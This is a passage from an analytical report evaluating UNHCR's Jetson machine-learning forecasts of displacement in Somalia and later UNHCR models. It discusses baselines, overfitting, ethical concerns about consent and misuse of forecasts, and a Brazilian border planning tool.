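The standard deviation of these arrivals, 7,700, allows a rough comparison with UNHCR's R² figures. If the test months varied by about that much, the perceptron's R² would be 0.33 and the plain average's 0.30, both far below 0.70. Combining the regions should have made a high R² easier to get, since some of the variation is the difference between regions with many arrivals, like Banadir, and regions with few, like Nugaal. However, these were different models from the ones in UNHCR's claim, and Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz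 did not rerun the formulas from Experiment 1.

The long short-term memory network is the clearest case of overfitting. Its error one month ahead rose from 1,377 in training to 6,555 in the test. AdaBoost and the random forest had the same problem to a lesser degree. The error of the plain average fell by over 1,200 people between the two periods, so the test months seem to have been easier overall. The perceptron's lower error in the test is therefore not evidence of special skill.

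The scores also leave out the places with the poorest records. To compare all the methods on the same cases, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz dropped any month for which one of the methods lacked an earlier arrivals figure it needed, which favoured regions with steady data collection. Among the regions they could score, the better machine-learning models tended to do well in busy ones such as Banadir but badly compared with the baselines in quiet ones such as Awdal. Field staff cared most about the busy regions, so the models may have been somewhat more useful than the overall scores suggest.

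### The choice of baseline

All eight of Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz's models beat a baseline that repeated the previous month's arrivals, and the perceptron's error was 27 percent lower. On this comparison alone, the models would look successful, but the baseline is weak in Somalia because arrivals come in short bursts. When a region that normally receives 1,000 people receives 20,000 for a single month, repeating the last figure misses the surge and then wrongly forecasts another the next month. A long-term average makes only the first of these errors.

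Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz tried 70 baselines, which they give as one reason simple forecasts did so well in their study. Huynh and Basu (2018), however, found that machine learning beat their baselines in *Forecasting Internally Displaced Population Migration Patterns in Syria and Yemen*, which forecast monthly movements between provinces one month ahead. Their baselines included historical averages as well as the last observation, so weak baselines alone cannot explain the difference. Huynh and Basu also got better results with logarithms of the counts, whereas the Somali models used raw numbers.

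Neither UNHCR nor Global Pulse published a comparison with the forecasts that field staff would have made on their own. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz regard this as the true benchmark, but note that many aid organisations do not formally record how they reach their decisions. A model could be less accurate than an average and still be more accurate than the guess an office uses to order supplies.

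### Sudden surges

The models generally followed the rise and fall of arrivals but underestimated the size of sudden surges, even in their training data. The long short-term memory network came closer on that data, apparently because it had overfitted.

Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz still defend machine learning. They argue that an average of past arrivals can never warn of an unusual event, while a machine-learning model can at least forecast a break from the trend, even if it gets the size wrong. This is a good argument for continuing the research. If 30,000 people are about to reach a region that usually gets 3,000, a forecast of 10,000 would be a useful warning despite its large error, but its RMSE would be only modestly lower than that of a forecast of 3,000.

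This argument is about what such models could do, but Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz did not measure how many surges their models signalled in advance or how often the models gave false alarms. They proposed doing so in future, either by scoring models only on unusual months or by training them to forecast a category, such as a large increase, instead of an exact number.

### UNHCR's newer models

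UNHCR's later forecasting models take the second route. They cover much larger areas than Jetson did and forecast refugee movements across borders.

| | Jetson models in the Global Pulse study | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Number of IDPs arriving in a month | Probability of a large or suddenly rising outflow of refugees and asylum-seekers | Size category of refugee and asylum-seeker outflows |
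| Area | 18 regions of Somalia | 219 countries | 6,221 grid squares in 25 African countries |
| Months ahead | 1 and 3 | 1, 3 and 6 | 1, 3 and 6 |
| Test period | January 2019 to August 2020 | March to June 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
| Against a naive baseline | About level | Beat a forecast of the most common outcome; no test against past flows | Well ahead on one measure, about level on another |

Henningsen's *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (2025) assigns each country to one of three classes each month: a sudden increase to a high outflow, a high outflow without a sudden increase, or a low outflow. The lowest threshold for a high outflow is 2,000 people a year, or about 167 a month. At that threshold, sudden increases make up about 3 percent of cases, other high outflows 33 percent, and low outflows 64 percent.

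The model gives a probability for each class, and Henningsen scores it mainly by log loss, which heavily penalises confident but wrong forecasts. One month ahead, the log loss was 0.26, roughly the same as always giving the true outcome a 77 percent chance. Giving every country the same probabilities for the three classes (3, 33 and 64 percent) would produce a log loss of about 0.76, so the model learned something about which countries were at risk.

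It is less clear that the model beats a naive baseline like the one used for Jetson. Countries with a high outflow one month often have one the next, and Henningsen does not report how well last month's class would have predicted this month's. That baseline would be of little use for predicting sudden increases, where the model could be most valuable. But if increases were as rare in the test months as in the data overall, there were only about 26 of them. The model also overestimated the chance of an increase when it gave one a high probability. Henningsen used the test data when adjusting the probabilities, which may have made the scores look better than they should.

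Scores improved at higher thresholds, and Henningsen concludes that large crises leave stronger signals, which may be true. A simpler possible explanation is that more countries fall below a higher threshold, which makes it easier to score well by forecasting a low outflow.

The 2026 model forecasts how many refugees and asylum-seekers will leave each grid square, which is about 55 kilometres across. UNHCR's *Predicting forced displacement in the context of climate change* (2026) gives its accuracy as around 99 percent for movements of up to 10 people, 85 percent for 11 to 500, and just over 53 percent for more than 500. The 99 percent figure is unremarkable because nobody left in 90.5 percent of the monthly records. The 53 percent figure means the model missed nearly half of the large movements.

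UNHCR did compare this model with a naive baseline, which repeats the last observed category. For large movements, it used the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of warnings that prove correct, and recall is the share of real events that the model catches. The area summarises the trade-off between the two across all possible alarm levels, with 1 as a perfect score. UNHCR's technical brief gives these results for the version of the model used for large movements:

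| Months ahead | Naive baseline | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

These are big improvements, and random guessing would score below 0.01 because large movements are rare. But the measure puts the baseline at a disadvantage because the baseline only names a category, whereas the model gives a probability and lets users choose the level that triggers an alarm.

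The gain was much smaller on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for a single set of category forecasts. Across all three categories, the baseline scored 0.756 at three months, and the version that UNHCR chose for small and medium movements scored 0.780. At six months, that version scored 0.598, below the baseline's 0.653, while the version for large movements scored slightly higher than the baseline, at 0.667. The baselines in UNHCR's brief do not include a long-run average, the kind of forecast that Jetson's models struggled to beat.

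The model's showcase example should be treated with the same caution. In August 2024 the model forecast high risk for February 2025 in Darfur, Burkina Faso and parts of eastern Congo, and the forecast closely matched what happened. These places already had long-running crises, so a forecast that the crises would simply continue would also have done well.

Adding climate data to the 2026 model raised its score for large movements by up to 5 percent, mainly in East and West Africa. This partly answers one of Jetson's original questions, which was how much climate data improves a forecast.

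None of these scores can be ranked against Jetson's. An error of 6,288 people cannot be compared with the score of a model that forecasts a category, and refugees crossing a border may behave differently from families moving within Bay. Jetson's closest successor is a model of displacement by floods inside Somalia, which UNHCR is developing with the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology. UNHCR's *Climate and Displacement Workshop* (2025) calls its performance "promising" but gives no error figures.

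## How the forecasts were to be used, and the ethical dispute

UNHCR wanted Jetson's forecasts for contingency planning, in which an office decides before an emergency who will do what, and with which supplies. After consulting staff in Somalia, the Innovation Service chose to forecast one to three months ahead, which it considered the right lead time for preparing a response. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz give the example of an office that must order supplies six weeks before it needs them. Such an office needs a two-month forecast. The one-month forecasts of Experiment 1 would have come too late for that order, but they could still have helped an office move staff or stock already in the country.

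### From a number to a band on a map

A map on UNHCR's 2019 website placed each region of Somalia in one of three bands: "moderate", "high" or "critical". To assign the bands, the team ran several models, compared their forecasts with actual arrivals, chose the best model according to what UNHCR called "human decision-making rules", and converted its forecast into a range. On the website, UNHCR listed fit to past data and average error as the two criteria for choosing a model, but did not explain how staff weighed them.

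It also doesn't explain how many arrivals made a region "critical". This matters because ten thousand arrivals in a month is ordinary for Banadir but about 21 times the average for Nugaal. If the same cut-offs applied everywhere, Banadir would nearly always have looked critical, but if each region had its own, two regions in the same band could have needed very different amounts of food.

Bands are still a sensible way to present an uncertain forecast. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz warn that an exact figure, such as 1,218 arrivals, can make a forecast look more certain than it is. They suggest basing bands on decisions, for example by defining a large increase as the number of extra people who would require a new shelter. UNHCR published nothing linking Jetson's bands to decisions, so an office that saw its region move from "high" to "critical" still had to work out what to do.

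UNHCR wanted to automate more of this process. It planned a package that field offices could run themselves and that would pick the best algorithm for the next month. It hoped to minimise human decision-making and "interference" where they were not relevant. The internal dashboard that UN Global Pulse built gave people a larger role by letting them compare every model's forecast and examine the input data.

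Comparing forecasts shows staff how much the models disagree, but it also lets a manager pick whichever forecast suits a plan already made. Angenendt and Koch (2024) observe in *Migration forecasting* that figures in migration policy often serve mainly to justify decisions that politicians have already taken. Aid agencies can use figures in the same way.

### Whether Jetson was ready for use

UNHCR's 2019 website describes the third version of Jetson as "a functioning technology". However, UNHCR tells readers of its page for the project's code to treat the information as an indication of potential movements. It does not endorse the accuracy or reliability of any advice or analysis based on the predictions, and says that anyone who relies on them does so at their own risk. In 2022, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz still wanted to improve their models "prior to deployment".

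These statements can all be true. Software can function, producing a forecast every month, even if the forecasts are not good enough to plan with. Disclaimers are common on public websites, and the 2022 study covers later models than the ones UNHCR was advertising. But a field officer who read about a functioning technology with "75% to 99% accuracy" would reasonably have expected reliable forecasts.

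UNHCR's data scientists presented Jetson more cautiously to other specialists. At a workshop in The Hague in April 2019, Rebeca Moreno Jiménez and Sofia Kyriazi showed what the organisers called preliminary results. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019) reported that most of the models presented there were pilots and needed more validation. The Centre recommended using them alongside existing analysis until that was done.

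Moreno Jiménez and Luengo-Oroz later co-wrote a paper that took a similar view of the whole field. *Are machine learning technologies ready to be used for humanitarian work* (Sekara, Karsai and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the new tools are "not yet ready to be rolled out on a large scale". Most of its evidence concerns estimates of poverty and development from mobile phones, social media and satellite images, but one experiment is relevant to any forecasting system. The researchers trained a model to estimate poverty in Iraq from one month of phone data and tested it on data from one to five months later. Its performance fell sharply, sometimes from one month to the next.

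They also argue that developers should test and evaluate models before releasing them, because mistakes directly affect people's lives. UNHCR had put Jetson's forecasts online while still experimenting. Doing so is compatible with this advice if the forecasts were only a demonstration, as the disclaimer implies, but less so if UNHCR expected offices to act on them.

### Evidence that anyone acted on a forecast

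Holmstrom gives the most favourable account of Jetson's use. Holmstrom cites UNHCR's website to report that the predictions were accurate for 11 of the 18 regions as of 2018, and says this enabled UNHCR to move resources between camps in advance. Holmstrom estimates that this likely saved tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars, but names no camp, shipment or budget and gives no source for the savings. The estimate seems to be inferred from the accuracy figure.

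Holmstrom also suggests that UNHCR could only gain from Jetson because the agency would have wasted money without it. This doesn't follow, because a forecast can be less accurate than the guess it replaces. If 6,000 people arrived, and Jetson had forecast 1,000 when staff would have guessed 5,000, using the forecast would have made the response worse.

UNHCR's website and project pages, UN Global Pulse's account and the 2022 study do not name any decision that a Jetson forecast changed. An office may have used a forecast without publicising it. Good evidence of a changed decision would include a dated forecast and the plans from before and after it, but no such evidence has come to light.

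Other forecasting projects share this difficulty. *Predictive analytics in humanitarian action* (Hernandez and Roberts, 2020) mapped 49 of them over 14 days in May 2020, and recommended follow-up interviews with the agencies to check their claims and find out which projects were still active. UNHCR lists the study on its Jetson page, but being included in such a survey is not evidence that a project helped anyone.

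### Governments and armed groups

Most of the ethical objections come from work on humanitarian forecasting in general. Angenendt and Koch worry that predictions of refugee movements could stoke public fears, leading governments to close border crossings to asylum seekers or encouraging racist attacks. *Predicting how a crisis unfolds* suggests that the regimes people are fleeing could use forecasts to block their escape. In *Seeing is Predicting*, a report on a workshop at Oxford, Iazzolino, McGeer and Stremlau (2022) include the targeting of groups or individuals among the dangers of using such data.

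UNHCR protected people mainly by combining their records into monthly totals for whole regions. This works fairly well against an armed group looking for a particular family, because a total for all of Bay would not reveal the location of a house or camp. It works less well against a government that wants to keep refugees out, since a rough number of expected arrivals is enough for it to act at its border. The forecast for Dollo Ado was therefore the most sensitive that Jetson attempted.

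Keeping forecasts secret would reduce this danger but also make them less useful. UN Global Pulse lists advocating to governments on behalf of refugees as one use of such models, and advocates have to show officials the numbers. A forecast of 20,000 arrivals can support a request for shelters or for border guards. Hernandez and Roberts recommend both publishing more open data and taking a precautionary approach to collecting and protecting data, which involves the same tension.

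Neither Angenendt and Koch nor *Predicting how a crisis unfolds* gives a case in which a forecast from Jetson or a similar tool led to a border closure or an attack. This is only weak reassurance, because aid organisations tend not to report harmful incidents involving data, as the Humanitarian Data Science and Ethics Group's *A framework for the ethical use of advanced data science methods* (April 2020), also listed on UNHCR's Jetson page, warns. A simpler explanation in Jetson's case may be that few people acted on its forecasts, which gave them little chance to do harm.

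### Consent

Jetson's counts came from interviews with people who had just fled their homes. Someone who needs food and shelter may not feel free to refuse an interviewer's questions. Holmstrom asks whether refugees had agreed to let agencies share their data, and points out that UNHCR kept the original records on its network even though the models used anonymous totals.

Aggregating data protects people's privacy, but it does not resolve the question of consent or prevent harm to groups. A forecast can affect everyone who flees a region without identifying any of them, so Angenendt and Koch want data protection to cover groups as well as individuals. They also say it is unclear whether displaced people can keep their data out of a model's training set, or get redress if a forecast harms them.

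UNHCR can reply that it consulted refugees, who suggested tracking the prices of goats and water. This gave them real influence over the model, beyond just supplying data. But asking refugees which prices to track is different from asking them whether UNHCR should publish forecasts of their movements, and who should see them. Hernandez and Roberts recommend including affected people in every part of a project. McElhinney, who heads the CDAC Network, which works on communication with people in crises, goes further. *Community-in-the-loop* argues that aid works best when those people can question the system that serves them.

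The Ethics Group adds that agencies must not treat affected communities as "test beds". Its test is fairly clear. Nobody should use humanitarian work to pilot a technology that would be illegal in a country such as Britain or the United States. Jetson probably passes. Angenendt and Koch say the European Union's asylum and border agencies are also developing machine-learning forecasts of arrivals, and Jetson's experiments used past records and did not withhold aid from anyone for comparison.

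### People whom nobody counts

Because PRMN's counts have documented gaps, Jetson could overlook people. A region with few interviewers can look calm on a map while people are fleeing through it. If aid is then allocated using the map, the region gets less help and perhaps fewer staff to record the next movement. Participants at the Hague workshop worried about a related problem they called "ossification", in which a model learns the present state of the world and makes it harder to change.

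Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz argue that aid could hardly reach the places that interviewers can't enter. This is a reasonable defence of a forecast used for delivering supplies. It is a weaker defence if managers also use forecasts to raise money or argue for access, because those places may be where they most need to argue for access.

Overall accuracy figures can hide this kind of failure. Sekara and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that is 80 percent accurate overall but works only 10 percent of the time in poor regions. They want developers to report results separately for different places and groups. By that standard, UNHCR's range of "75% to 99%" was better than a single average, but readers also needed to know which regions were at the bottom of the range and which UNHCR had been unable to assess.

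More recent criticism concerns false data rather than missing data. Johnson (2026) draws on the use of AI in Myanmar to describe the danger of a system treating government propaganda as crisis data. Jetson was less exposed to this danger because its inputs were mostly counts, prices and measurements, although its data on violence depended on what people reported.

### Who answers for a bad forecast

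Suppose Jetson had forecast few arrivals in Bay for a given month, the office had sent its supplies elsewhere, and 10,000 people had arrived. The data scientists could say that staff should have used their own judgement, and the staff could answer that they had followed the model. Under UNHCR's disclaimer, the risk fell on whoever relied on the advice. Such a dispute is harder to settle when nobody can explain why the model produced its forecast.

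Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz acknowledge the common criticism that machine-learning models are "black boxes". They recommend showing which inputs influenced a forecast most, giving a range of likely outcomes, and displaying several good models side by side. These measures help staff decide how far to trust a forecast but do not settle who is responsible for it.

UNHCR's other safeguard was human judgement, since staff still set the rules for choosing a model. Their judgement helps only if they have time, other information and the authority to reject a forecast. Iazzolino and colleagues describe a Philippine typhoon programme that divides decisions between the model and people more clearly. Before a typhoon makes landfall, a model estimates how many houses the storm will destroy in each municipality. If the estimate passes a set threshold, aid agencies begin agreed actions, and local committees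 choose which households receive help. UNHCR published no comparable threshold or agreed action for Jetson.

### False alarms and missed crises

A forecast that is too high can divert food from a place that needs it to one that doesn't, and one that is too low can leave new arrivals with nothing. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz point out that organisations may prefer either error. They may prefer to forecast too low because a false alarm costs money and leaves visible evidence, while a low forecast triggers no action that anyone can criticise. Humanitarian principles favour forecasting too high, and Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz mention an aid worker who would rather destroy expired medical supplies than run short.

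They suggest penalising the two errors differently when training a model. In a simple version, with $y$ for the people who arrive and $\hat{y}$ for the number an office prepares for,

$$\text{Cost} = a \times \max(y-\hat{y},\,0) + b \times \max(\hat{y}-y,\,0)$$

Here $a$ is the loss for each person left without supplies, and $b$ is the loss for each person who is supplied for but does not come. The expected loss is lowest when the office prepares for a number of arrivals that has a probability $a/(a+b)$ of being enough. If a shortage is four times as bad per person as a surplus, that probability is 80 percent, so the office should expect to run short in one month out of five.

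The developers judged the Somali models by error measures that treated overestimates and underestimates equally. The models tended to underestimate surges, which humanitarian principles treat as worse than overestimating them. An office could have added a safety margin, but to choose its size, it would have needed the range of likely arrivals as well as the central forecast.

Defenders of forecasting reply that acting late also does harm, as it did at Dollo Ado in 2011. Mark Lowcock, then the UN's emergency relief coordinator, told the Hague workshop that forecasts could trigger responses earlier and save more lives. This is a strong argument for acting on early signs of a crisis, but it supports Jetson only if Jetson's forecasts were better than the signs staff already had.

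### The Brazilian border tool

Moreno Jiménez, Kyriazi, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz later worked on a tool for Brazil's border with Venezuela. Brazil had closed the border in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and UNHCR needed to plan for its reopening. *Modeling Population Movements under Uncertainty at the Border in Humanitarian Crises* (De Nieves Gutiérrez de Rubalcava, Sánchez Piñeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that combines current signs of movement (such as internet searches about the border), machine-learning forecasts 30 days ahead, and a simulation of what would happen in the shelters.

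The simulation follows people through five stages: wanting to leave, waiting at the border, registering, living in a shelter and moving elsewhere in Brazil. Planners use sliders to change the assumptions. If 500 people arrive each day and staff can register only 300, the queue grows by 200 a day and reaches 2,000 after ten days. Planners can see how much a larger registration team would help, or when the shelters would fill up.

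The simulation shows what would follow if a given number of people came, without having to predict that number. This was more useful during the closure because there was no comparable period to train a model on. The simulation also used no sensitive data, so UNHCR could share it with outside partners. It still depends on judgement, because the developers based the sliders' ranges on past experience, and an unprecedented influx might exceed them.

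UNHCR's staff in Brazil helped design the tool over a year and a half, and De Nieves Gutiérrez de Rubalcava and colleagues report two effects on operations. The federal government decides whether to open new emergency shelters, and the extra evidence in the contingency plan helped UNHCR and its partners turn a political argument into a technical negotiation. UNHCR also learned to recognise seasonal movements and gave the authorities evidence for adjusting the shelter response. The paper gives no figure for the shelter places this added or saved, but it identifies who made the decisions and how the tool influenced them, which is more than UNHCR has published about Jetson.

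### A warning without the money

A forecast may reach the right people without changing what they can do. Participants at the Hague workshop discussed a new forecast of poor rains in the Horn of Africa and debated why existing forecasts had not been enough to make decision-makers act.

Somalia faced a similar problem in October 2026. The UN's International Organization for Migration and the Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation, projected that 874,319 people could be displaced between October and December, 92 percent of them by floods. allAfrica's *UN Agency Warns Nearly 874,000 Could Be Displaced By Floods in Somalia* (2026) reports that the towns at greatest risk were Beletweyne, with nearly 229,000 people, and Gaalkacyo, with 82,000.

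The news reports do not explain how the two organisations made the projection. According to Angenendt and Koch, the Danish Refugee Council has a model called AHEAD that forecasts internal displacement in Somalia, but the reports do not connect it to this figure. The reports also give no range of uncertainty, and publishing a number as exact as 874,319 could encourage the false confidence that Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz warned about. Agencies also have a reason to publicise large numbers, and Angenendt and Koch note that the Danish Refugee Council openly names fundraising as one of its motives for forecasting. That does not make the projection wrong, and rivers were already rising at Dollow and Jowhar when IOM issued its warning.

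IOM wanted $16.62 million to help more than 517,000 people, or about $32 each. It had secured 14.4 percent, according to Xinhua's *IOM warns Somalia floods could displace 874,000 people* (2026). That is about $2.4 million, enough for some 74,000 people at the same rate. IOM knew which towns were most at risk and was already mapping evacuation routes with the Somali authorities, but it lacked the money to build the relocation sites or deliver enough shelter and clean water.
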